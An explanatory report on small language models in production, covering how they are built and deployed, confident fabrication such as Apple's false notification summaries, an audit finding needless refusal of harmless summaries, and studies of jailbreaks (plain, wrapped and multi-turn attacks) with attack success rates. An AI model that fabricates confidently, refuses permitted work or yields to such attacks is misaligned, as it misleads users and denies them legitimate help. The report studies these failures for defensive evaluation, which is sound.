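# Safety and Reliability of Small Language Models in Production

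## Small language models and how they reach production

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, adds one token to the end of the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that store what it learns. The largest models of 2026 have trillions of parameters and need a data centre. A small language model has few enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single modest processor.

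Definitions of "small" vary. Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, a preprint about putting a model into a phone game, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, a conference paper covering 59 models, set it at 5 billion. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in the survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, go up to 12 billion and occasionally 20 billion. The consumer-device test seems the most sensible, and about 10 billion parameters is still a fair estimate of its limit. These differences matter when comparing failure rates, because a rate measured on models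 under 5 billion may not hold for one of 9 billion.

By that definition, the small models of late 2026 include Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion), Meta's Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion, and the 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core, which Apple announced in June 2026 for its own devices. Alibaba's MNN-Pocket-0.3B is smaller still, taking up 173 MB according to KV.by's *Alibaba представила компактную ИИ-модель MNN-Pocket-0.3B*. Its developers advise against using it for complex mathematics or large coding jobs.

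Parameter counts are getting harder to interpret, though. The "E" in Gemma 4 E2B stands for "effective", and Datawhale's *Gemma 4 Model Introduction* lists 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion in total, with large lookup tables making up the difference. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced stores 20 billion parameters in flash and activates 1 to 4 billion of them for each request. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* describes a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 5.9 GB, small enough for many laptops. Whether these models are "small" is partly a matter of judgment, but their operators (the companies or developers that build them into products and answer for what they do there) face most of the same problems as operators of models that are clearly small.

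### Making a small model

The first step is pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions of the next token. The result, a base model, can continue a document but follows requests poorly, so Wang and colleagues left base models out of their tests.

Many developers then use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Apple used a version of this method with Google's large Gemini models. Its AI lead, Amar Subramanya, describes Apple's smaller models as "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models" in The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026). Distillation is cheap and works well, but a student may learn the teacher's fluent style more completely than its factual knowledge, since it has far fewer weights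 in which to store facts.

Next, the developer trains the model to follow instructions by showing it requests paired with good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually rewarding better replies over worse ones (reinforcement learning or a related method). Refusal training uses the same methods, with examples of harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and geography. No separate rule in the model blocks a harmful answer, so anything that later changes the weights can also change how the model responds to harmful requests.

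Then the developer compresses the model, mainly by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Google lists Gemma 4 E2B as needing 11.4 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, 2.9 GB at 4 bits, and 1.1 GB in a mobile build that takes some layers down to 2 bits. Google says that compressing a finished model can reduce its quality, but that simulating the compression during training lets the model learn to compensate and perform "nearly identically" to the original. This is a vendor's claim about general quality, and it doesn't cover whether the model refuses requests as reliably after compression.

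The last step is fine-tuning for one task, which often happens outside the vendor's control. A common technique, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes the adapter training that Apple offers to app developers. Sharma and Mehta recommend collecting 10,000 to 50,000 records of successful interactions, training one adapter per kind of task, and then quantizing the result to 4 or 8 bits. An operator who follows this recipe has changed the model twice since the vendor last tested it.

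Third parties also modify small models. In summer 2026, Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open models, reported 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more added each day (quoted in Constellation Research, 2026). Unsloth, a community account that publishes already compressed versions of models, was the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. The weights in a product may therefore come from someone other than the vendor or the operator.

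### One request through a deployed configuration

The deployed configuration is everything that shapes an answer: the weights, number format, chat template, system prompt, sampling settings, filters, runtime software and hardware. Following one request is the easiest way to see how these parts work.

Suppose a heating engineer in a cellar with no phone signal types into a tablet app: "Boiler at number 12 is losing pressure again. Book me a return visit on Tuesday and remind me what the cold pressure should be."

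The app first builds the input by joining the engineer's message to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and perhaps the job record. Mistakes at this step are mundane. Oliveira's early prompt, for example, referred to "the provided function", left over from an abandoned design, when the model had no function to call. He also found that the language code "pt" did not reliably produce Portuguese, while writing "Brazilian Portuguese" in full did. The quality of his game's output dropped after about three generations in one session, so he began opening fresh sessions.

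Next, the runtime wraps the text in a chat template, the set of markers that separate the operator's instructions, the user's turn and the model's turn. Instruction and refusal training use one particular template. The model accepts any sequence of tokens, so a different template raises no error, but the model may ignore the system prompt, run on past the end of its answer or refuse less often. This mistake is easy to make because conversion tools can swap the template. For example, the command in Google's *Gemma 4* documentation for packaging E2B includes an option that overrides it.

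Most of the failures that people associate with AI occur at this stage, when the model generates its answer. The model may confabulate, presenting a made-up answer as fact, such as a plausible pressure for a boiler it has no data on. It may decline a harmless question because the words "pressure" and "boiler" resemble something dangerous, or comply with a request that is dangerous. Damage from compression or fine-tuning also shows up at this point, as do device problems. Oliveira cites a documented fault in one runtime, MLC LLM, that freezes the screen for 20 to 50 seconds on some phones when the model first starts.

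A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler uses those probabilities to choose one. The sampler's main setting, temperature, controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero it always picks the most likely token, which makes answers repeatable but can cause a small model to repeat itself in a loop. At higher settings, the same question may get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next.

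Some products then screen the text with a filter, though many do not. The filter is often a guard model, a separate classifier trained to spot unsafe content. Apple uses guard models specific to each language. A filter can miss harmful text or block harmless text, and on a phone it uses memory that the main model also needs.

Finally, the app reads the output and acts on it. To book the visit, the model must produce a tool call, a structured instruction telling other software what to do, typically written in JSON. If a bracket is missing, the app cannot read the call and reports an error. If the JSON is valid but contains the wrong house number, a van goes to the wrong house. Apple's developer framework offers guided generation, which forces the output into a structure the developer specifies, but the house number can still be wrong.

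### Why the shipped model differs from the benchmarked one

Vendors publish test scores for a configuration that suits the test. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, ran the benchmarks on its Qwen3.5-2B model card at temperature 1.0 with a strong penalty on tokens that had already appeared. Sharma and Mehta recommend temperature 0 for structured output. Wang and colleagues turned off random sampling so that others could reproduce their jailbreak results. Oliveira found in May 2026 that the interface to Gemini Nano, the model built into Android, exposes no sampling settings, so apps that use it cannot change them. A developer may therefore ship a configuration that none of these sources tested.

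"Thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, makes a bigger difference. It costs time and battery, so a phone app may well switch it off. Qwen publishes scores both ways:

| Test (percent) | 2B, thinking off | 2B, thinking on | 0.8B, thinking off | 0.8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 55.3 | 66.5 | 29.7 | 42.3 |
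| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.2 | 78.6 | 52.1 | 44.0 |

Turning thinking off lowers the 2B model's instruction-following score by 17 points but raises the 0.8B model's by 8, so developers can't apply a general correction to published scores. The headline table on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page gives results in thinking mode only.

The number format can also differ between the original model and the version that operators run. Google distributes Gemma 4 E2B in versions for servers, desktop programs and phones, and the phone version needs about a tenth of the memory of the 16-bit original. Qwen says its 2B model is for prototyping, task-specific fine-tuning, and research or development. An operator who releases it unmodified to the public is going beyond that purpose, and Qwen's scores are weak evidence of how it will perform there.

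### Why operators choose small models, and what they give up

Cost is usually the first reason to choose a small model. Sharma and Mehta estimate that common agent calls cost 10 to 30 times less than with a large model, but they label the figures in their comparison table "representative" and tell readers to fill in their own measurements, so the estimate is best treated as rough. Speed depends heavily on the device. Google measured 0.3 seconds to the first token for its E2B model on a Galaxy S26 Ultra's graphics processor, against 7.8 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer.

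Privacy may be the stronger motive in regulated industries. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* describes a bank's choice as sending customer data to a cloud vendor or keeping it in-house. In ITPro's *Are small language models finally having their moment?*, Peter Schneider, a product manager at the Finnish software company Qt Group, makes the same point about medical and defence customers who will never connect to a public cloud. On-device models run on the user's own hardware without sending text to a server, so they also work without a connection, as in cellars and aeroplanes. VentureBeat reported that the smallest Qwen3.5 models even run in a web browser.

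Good figures on adoption are scarce. The research firm Gartner forecasts, according to ITPro, that by 2027 organizations will use small task-specific models three times as much as large ones. The best measured figure is for downloads. According to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), Hugging Face's summer report found that models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and models over 100 billion for 1%. This is good evidence that developers choose small models, but poor evidence about products in use, because an automated test can download a model a thousand times, one download can end up on a million phones, and the site hosts many small models that only classify or index text.

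In exchange, operators tend to give up some protections that come with large hosted chatbots, such as moderation on the server. A company that hosts a model can screen requests with powerful filters and trace abuse to an account. Wang and colleagues point out that offline use makes abuse far harder to trace, and that edge devices lack the capacity to run heavy filters.

Another is a stronger model to fall back on. Small models know much less than larger ones. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 E2B scores 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the 31-billion-parameter version scores 84.3%. On narrow skills, a small model may do better than a larger one. ASCII's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表* reports a claim by Liquid AI, an MIT spinoff, that its 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3 beats Qwen3.5-9B on a test of tool calls (71.4 against 62.8) but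 trails it on GPQA Diamond (63.4 against 80.4). A small model can therefore suit a fixed job but handle other requests badly. Apple deals with this by using a router that decides whether a request stays on the device or goes to its servers, but the engineer in the cellar has no stronger model to turn to.

The third loss is a human reader. Typical business uses include sorting thousands of support tickets and pulling figures from invoices, which companies automate so that nobody has to look at each one.

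### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud if it produces an error message, a crash, a frozen screen or gibberish, and silent if it raises no error and looks like normal output, such as a fluent wrong answer or a valid action that nobody wanted. Silent failures are harder to notice. Apple's notification summaries, for example, misreported news headlines in fluent English without raising a software error.

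Oliveira's game had both kinds of failure. His models wrapped JSON in stray formatting, translated its field names, or stopped halfway through, and the parser failed each time. They also produced valid JSON with wrong contents, such as a word with the wrong number of letters. The second problem is worse because the parser doesn't catch it, but code can count letters, so a simple check made that error detectable. No comparable check can tell whether a hint about a word is true. Over five days he cut the model's job from generating whole puzzles to writing three short hints about words from a curated list, with pre-written hints as a fallback.

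How loud, or noticeable, a failure is depends on the whole configuration, and an operator can make it more or less so. Gibberish is obvious to a person but goes unnoticed when a program stores it in a database. A fallback like the one in Oliveira's game keeps the player happy, but it also hides how often the model fails unless the developer logs each use. Harmful compliance is among the most silent failures because the user got the answer they asked for and has no reason to complain. Crash reports and support tickets mostly record loud failures, so an operator who relies on them will tend to overrate a model that often gives fluent but wrong answers.

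## Confident wrong answers and needless refusals

In December 2024, some iPhone owners saw an alert under the BBC's name saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. He hadn't, and the BBC had never reported that he had. The alert came from Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple had launched in Britain that week. One of them condenses several notifications into a single line. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the rest of the line, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate. The BBC complained to Apple that its audience must be able to trust anything that appears in its name, including notifications.

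On 21 November the feature also apparently merged three *New York Times* stories into an alert that included "Netanyahu arrested", although the newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister. A ProPublica journalist drew attention to the screenshot, which the BBC could not verify. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes two more false alerts with the BBC's logo. One, sent before the world darts final, said Luke Littler had won it, and the other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

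MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* reported that the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders had asked Apple to disable the summaries, which were on by default. Apple did not answer the BBC until January 2025, when it promised only to make the role of AI clearer. After another error, in a summary of *Washington Post* content, Apple turned the feature off for news and entertainment apps and italicized the summaries for all other apps. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn.

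The feature returned six months later. Users now choose which categories of app to summarize, and news summaries appear in italics with a label naming Apple Intelligence as their source, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Anyone who turns them on for news sees a red warning, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Apple has disclosed little about what it changed in the model. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, a reporter who used to notice about one wrong summary a week could recall none since the return, though this is one person's recollection from one phone. Pearl's *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (2026)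 reports that the warning was still there in August 2026, and Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still lists the summaries as an option.

The false headlines appear to have come from a small model. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, says it is his "understanding" that Apple's own 3-billion-parameter model produced them on the phone. Morrison, in *Apple scraps Apple Intelligence news feature in wake of false headlines*, also attributes them to the on-device model. This is consistent with Apple's (2024) description of its design, in which it trained adapters on top of its compressed on-device model to summarize emails, messages and notifications, using example summaries from larger server models. Apple had people grade 750 summaries for each use and acknowledged that summaries sometimes drop important nuance. "Netanyahu arrested" is an error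 of that kind because it omits the word "warrant".

People caught these errors because the stories were public and the summaries carried a large broadcaster's name. Apple has not published how many error reports it received from users. No publisher will complain about a wrong summary of a private message, and only a recipient who reads the original could spot the mistake.

### Why small models make things up

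A language model always produces a next token, even when no token is very likely. Nearly all the probability is on one word after "The capital of France is", but it may be spread over dozens of plausible years after a question about the date of an obscure treaty. The sampler still selects one year, and the rest of the sentence is just as fluent. The reader sees the chosen year but can't see how widely the probability was spread.

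Small models lack the answer to a question more often than large ones because they store fewer facts. Instruction training makes the problem worse because most of its examples pair a question with an answer, so the model learns to respond to questions with answers. To abstain, the model would need an internal signal that it lacks the answer and training that links this signal to phrases like "I'm not sure". Both appear to be weak in small models, although vendors differ in how much they train models to abstain.

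Questions built on a false premise are the hardest test of this. "What year did the Treaty of Halverstone end the war?" refers to a treaty that does not exist, but it is phrased like an ordinary history question, so the natural answer is a year. The model has to recognise that the name matches nothing it has learned, which is harder if it has learned little about real treaties.

The notification errors are somewhat different because the facts were in the input. The model had to choose which words to drop while keeping each person attached to the right event. Morrison says the errors tend to start when the feature combines several stories. One wrong link between the suspect and the shooting in a murder case could have produced the Mangione alert, but that is a guess, as Apple has not explained the mechanism.

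AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, tested for this sort of wrong link with short texts about two people that left unclear which of them a statement referred to. One text, for instance, mentioned two clients, one of whom had tested positive for something. A faithful summary keeps the ambiguity. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that across 900 such texts, Apple's model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of the inventions followed a stereotype. In examples from The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the model assigned the positive test to the client described as gay and linked a Syrian student to terrorism. In more than 70,000 further texts with two professions and an ambiguous pronoun, the model settled on one person in 77% of cases.

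When AI Forensics ran the same ambiguous texts through Google's Gemma3-1B, which has a third as many parameters as Apple's model, Gemma invented associations in only 6% of cases. Parameter count limits how much a model can store, but training seems to matter at least as much for whether it guesses when information is missing. The researchers tested Apple's model through its interface for app developers, while the notification feature uses its own adapter, so the rate on the lock screen could be higher or lower than the one they measured.

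### Measuring confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if the model also indicates low confidence, and researchers have two standard ways to check whether it does. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, works out the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving bins with more answers more weight:

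$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them 90% confidence, and 45 of those are right (75%). It gives the other 40 50% confidence, and 18 of those are right (45%). The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

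AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 95, 90 and 60, and two wrong ones have 80 and 50, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six right-wrong pairs (all but 60 against 80). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

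A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If its confidence is 70% on every answer and it is right 70% of the time, its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no confidence threshold can separate its wrong answers from its right ones. AUROC is more useful for an operator who wants to withhold doubtful answers.

### The audit of Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026), a preprint published in August 2026, applied these measures to a model already on hundreds of millions of devices: the general model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple opens to app developers. Apple publishes its own results for a different configuration, which includes a private summarization adapter. The three researchers, two of them unaffiliated, chose the developer version because other companies can build it into products. They queried it on an ordinary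 laptop through the public interface.

It was compared with three open models of similar size. All four answered the same questions, and one automatic grader scored the answers. Throughout, "confident" means that the model rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100.

| Measure | Apple on-device | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
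| ECE, in points (lower is better) | 70.1 | 64.6 | 54.2 | 57.1 |
| Factual answers both confident and wrong (%) | 67.9 | 66.0 | 35.7 | 54.3 |
| False-premise questions confabulated (%) | 69.1 | 26.4 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Harmless texts refused (%) | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Summaries faithful to the source (%) | 86.2 | 81.3 | 74.3 | 68.1 |

The factual questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam. On these, Apple's model gave an average confidence of 98.8 whether it was right or wrong. Because its confidence stayed so high, its ECE is roughly 99 minus its accuracy, which implies an accuracy of about 29%. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the large ECE partly mechanical, and they rely on the AUROC instead. All four models have an AUROC of about 0.5, so showing users the models' stated confidence would not help them tell right answers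 from wrong ones. The grader also requires a near-exact match with the reference answer, so it may reject some correct answers over wording and understate the accuracy of all four models.

The false-premise test used 110 questions about things that do not exist or did not happen. Apple's model confidently answered 69.1% of them and declined or challenged the premise in the other 30.9%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of confident answers is wide, from 60% to 77%, but Gemma, the model with the next-highest rate, was more than 40 points lower. The test also included 150 ordinary questions with real answers as controls, and Apple's model refused only one of them (0.7%).

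Model size does not seem to explain the ranking. Gemma, the largest of the four at 4 billion parameters, confabulated more than three times as often as Ministral at 3 billion. The models are too close in size to expect much of a pattern, and the differences between vendors are much larger than any effect of size that might exist.

Pandey and colleagues list several caveats, some of them important. Apple's model ran on the laptop with guided generation turned on, while the other three ran on a hosted service. Guided generation gives the model a form with a field for the answer, which may itself nudge the model into filling it in. When the researchers reran the other models with random sampling, those models' rates moved by at most 3.5 points and the order did not change, but the models were still served differently from Apple's. The researchers recommend treating the comparison as context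 and putting more weight on the results within Apple's model.

The audit also did not record the model build or operating system. Apple announced a replacement in June 2026. It reported that its graders, who considered truthfulness among other things, preferred the new model's replies on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%. The audit may describe a model that Apple is already retiring, and its 69% figure does not establish a rate for small models in general.

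### Whether a user could tell

The more worrying part of the audit is what the errors look like. Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 confident short answers from Apple's model, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to predict from those features alone which answers were right.

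It reached an AUROC of 0.548, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.566. Both are slightly better than chance, since the confidence interval for the lower figure starts at 0.525, but they fall below 0.60, the minimum the researchers had set for a practical filter. A user who judges an answer by how it reads will therefore do little better than chance.

Two details in this part of the preprint are inconsistent. The researchers write that Apple's errors are harder to detect than those of any other model they tested, but their own figure for Gemma, 0.542, is slightly lower than Apple's. They also count 108 false-premise confabulations among the wrong answers, although 69.1% of 110 questions is only 76. Neither discrepancy changes the main finding much, but peer review should resolve them.

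The researchers acknowledge that the test covers cues in the text but not what the user already knows. A heating engineer would recognize that a cold pressure of 9 bar is wrong for a domestic boiler, but a tenant might not. The audit had no human subjects, so it could not measure how often people act on such answers.

### Needless refusals

Over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, is the opposite error. The audit tested each model on summarizing 310 harmless emails, news items and technical texts. Apple's model refused 57, or 18.4%, and the other three refused none. The researchers also tried the more permissive guardrail setting that Apple offers developers for tasks that transform existing text, but it changed the outcome for only one of 304 items.

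A larger model acting as judge rated 86.2% of the summaries from Apple's model as grounded, meaning that the source text supported them. This was the best score of the four models. A second judge model agreed with the first in 88% of cases, but no person checked either. The width of the confidence interval suggests that the 86.2% excludes the 57 refusals. If so, Apple's model produced a grounded summary for about 70% of the texts, behind Gemma's 81% and Llama's 74%.

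Pandey and colleagues interpret the two failures together as a sign that the model can't reliably judge when to withhold an answer. They point out that making the model stricter or looser overall can't fix both, since a looser setting would bring more confabulation and a stricter one more refusals. That seems right, but the two failures may have separate causes. A refusal usually depends on whether a text resembles something dangerous or sensitive, while abstaining on a false premise depends on noticing a gap in knowledge. Refusal training with many alarming words and few harmless counterexamples would produce the needless refusals without teaching the model anything about what it doesn't know. A refusal can also come from either the model's weights or a separate filter, and it is hard to tell which through the public interface.

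Who notices a needless refusal depends on the product. A person who taps "summarize" and gets an apology knows at once that the feature has failed, and may stop using it after the third time. A pipeline that summarizes customer emails overnight can store the apology in its database as if it were the summary. An operator can find these refusals by searching stored outputs for the model's usual refusal phrases, which is much easier than catching a confident wrong answer.

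### Checking a model against itself

If one answer gives no sign of whether it is right, several answers might. This is the idea behind self-consistency, an established method that Pandey and colleagues applied to Apple's model from the outside, without access to its weights or probabilities. In their version it works like this:

1. Put the same question to the model $k$ times, each time in a fresh session and with random sampling turned on. They used $k = 5$.
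2. Pull out the final answer from each reply, ignoring the wording around it.
3. Find the most common answer and work out what share of the replies agree with it.
4. If the share reaches a threshold, give that answer. If it doesn't, abstain or hand the question to a larger model.

Suppose the engineer asks for a boiler's cold pressure and the five replies are 1.0, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 2.0 bar. The most common answer appears only twice, so with a threshold of four the app would show "no reliable figure, check the manual". If all five replies were 1.2 bar, the app would show that figure. The replies need to be sampled randomly, because at temperature zero the model would give the same reply five times and the agreement would not show that the figure was reliable.

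Agreement among five replies did much better than any of the simpler signals tested. On free-form trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence, 0.513 for response length and 0.543 for a score based on hedging words. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.789, 0.519, 0.680 and 0.590, in the same order. Length helped with mathematics, perhaps because harder problems draw longer working, but on trivia it was barely better than chance.

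Filtering answers by self-consistency cut confident confabulation on 76 false-premise questions from 75.0% to 2.6%. (The starting figure differs from 69.1% because this test used fewer questions.) That result overstates how well the method works, because abstaining is always correct on such questions and a filter that blocked everything would score even better. On trivia, which is a fairer test, selective accuracy (the share of given answers that are correct) rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, while coverage (the share of questions answered) fell to 28.2%.

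The test had 103 questions. Without the filter, the model got 44 right and 59 wrong. With it, the model answered only 29 and got 24 right. The filter therefore removed 54 wrong answers but also 20 right ones, and it left nearly three in four questions unanswered. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It probably is for drug doses, but it would make a quiz app unusable. Because the model gave only 29 answers with the filter, its true accuracy on the questions it answers could be anywhere from about 65% to 92%.

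Generating five replies takes about five times the computation of generating one, which on a phone uses more battery and makes the user wait longer. The replies don't depend on each other, so a device can generate them in parallel to shorten the wait, though it still uses most of the energy. The researchers found that five samples capture most of the benefit, and they suggest saving the method for questions where a mistake would matter. An operator can also lower the threshold to answer more questions, but this leads to more errors.

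Self-consistency measures how much a model's answers vary, so it can miss errors the model makes consistently. If each reply has a probability $p$ of giving the model's most common answer to a question, all five replies give it with probability $p^5$. When the model is guessing and $p$ is 0.3, that happens about 0.2% of the time, so requiring all five to agree will nearly always block the guess. When $p$ is 0.9, it happens 59% of the time, whether or not the answer is true. A wrong answer can have a very high $p$ because of a common misconception in the training text, a mistake inherited from a teacher model during distillation, or a wrong figure in the operator's system prompt. The five wrong answers that got past the filter in the trivia test were presumably of this repeatable kind, and drawing more samples would not remove them.

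This probably also explains why the method did so well on questions with false premises. A model has no learned answer about a treaty that never existed, so its guesses vary. The gain will probably be smaller on questions where the model has learned something false.

The method is harder to apply to summaries, because two good summaries of the same email rarely use the same words. An app can't just count matching answers. It also has to check whether the summaries mean the same thing, and the audit did not test such a check. The method doesn't help with over-refusal either, since a model that declines the same harmless email five times out of five is consistent.

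## How well small models refuse harmful requests

Helping with a request the model should decline is a more dangerous error than over-refusal. Testers measure it with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives the harmful answer. A plain request asks for the harmful answer directly, and researchers call anything beyond that a jailbreak. One kind of jailbreak uses a published wrapper, which is ready-made text, usually from a public collection, that an attacker places around the request to get past the model's refusals. Another is a multi-turn conversation, in which the attacker works toward the request over several messages.

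### What refusal training does

Refusal training makes a model more likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. Because the model generates one token at a time, the opening strongly influences the rest of the reply. To refuse a harmful request that was not in its training examples, the model has to detect the request's similarity to those examples, and the effect of that similarity has to outweigh the training that rewarded answering.

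A small model may fail to refuse a reworded harmful request because it doesn't understand what is being asked, because its developer gave it few refusal examples, or both. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* that developers with only a few billion parameters to work with usually put helpfulness ahead of safety, but they did not test this explanation.

In the preprint *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026), an independent researcher, recorded the internal activations of two models as they read 120 pairs of refused and answered requests. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), the two groups lay 6.8 standard deviations apart for plain requests and 4.0 apart for wrapped ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gap was only 1.6 for plain requests, and wrapping cut it to 0.4, which leaves refusal and compliance almost indistinguishable. Because the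 study compared only two models of very different sizes, it can't establish whether size or training caused the contrast.

### Fifty-nine models under attack

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of small models, in a paper for the CCS 2026 security conference. They asked 59 models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters, 70 harmful questions using 12 methods. These included asking the question directly, wrapping it in a published prompt, holding a multi-turn conversation, and using software to rewrite the request automatically. A classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

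36 of the 59 models (61.0%) had an average attack success rate above 40% across the 12 methods. Twenty-two models (37.3%) gave harmful answers to plain requests more than half the time, so an attacker needed no skill. The table shows some of the better-known models and two larger ones for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Plain request (%) | Multi-turn (%) | Average of 12 methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
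| Gemma 3 270M | 0.27B | 12.9 | 31.4 | 20.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 14.3 | 54.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | 21.4 | 47.1 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 22.9 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 27.1 | 48.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4B | 22.9 | 38.6 | 40.5 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B (v1.0) | 1.1B | 71.4 | 41.4 | 58.8 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 1.6B | 75.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14B | 20.0 | 45.7 | 40.6 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 12B | 18.6 | 40.0 | 51.4 |

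The 61.0% figure is for the 59 models tested, which may differ a lot from the models that operators ship. Seven of the 59 are successive versions of TinyLlama, and the list includes neither Gemma 4 nor Qwen3.5. An operator who chooses a recent model from Google, Microsoft or Meta will probably do better than this figure, but even the best models in the table answered more than 10% of plain harmful requests.

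Low rates of harmful answers can also mislead. MobiLlama-1B gave the harmful answer to 64.3% of plain requests but only 8.6% of multi-turn ones. When the researchers scored how relevant replies were to the attacker's goal, the model families that seemed to resist complicated attacks scored lowest. These models gave fewer harmful answers because they couldn't follow the conversation, and they would fail at any complicated task for the same reason. This may partly explain the low average for Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in the table. Operators can't rely on this protection, because it lasts only as long as the model is bad at following instructions.

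The harmful answers were also often poor. In most of the weaker families, more than 40% of three-word sequences in the harmful replies were repeats, compared with under 5% for the two larger models. Such repetitive text is of little use to someone who wants working instructions, but it would still be a serious problem in a children's app, where reading unsafe text is itself harmful.

Attack success also varied by subject, from 17.5% for health consultations to 60.9% for government decision-making, averaged over all models and methods. Each subject had five questions, so the confidence intervals are about 27 points wide on average, and only the extremes differ reliably. Pal found that cybercrime and fraud requests succeeded more often than misinformation and weapons-related ones in 10 of 12 models. Testing only for help with chemical or biological weapons would therefore tend to overstate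 how well a model refuses harmful requests.

### What the resistant models have in common

Wang and colleagues looked for model traits associated with resistance to attacks, using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between parameter count and average attack success was 0.11, which chance could easily produce. For two attacks that use long, coherent text, it was 0.44 and 0.50, so larger models tended to do worse against those.

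Plain harmful requests tended to succeed less often against models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (correlation −0.71), while multi-turn attacks tended to succeed more often (0.54). More capable models are better at recognising a blunt harmful request, but they are also better at following an elaborate one.

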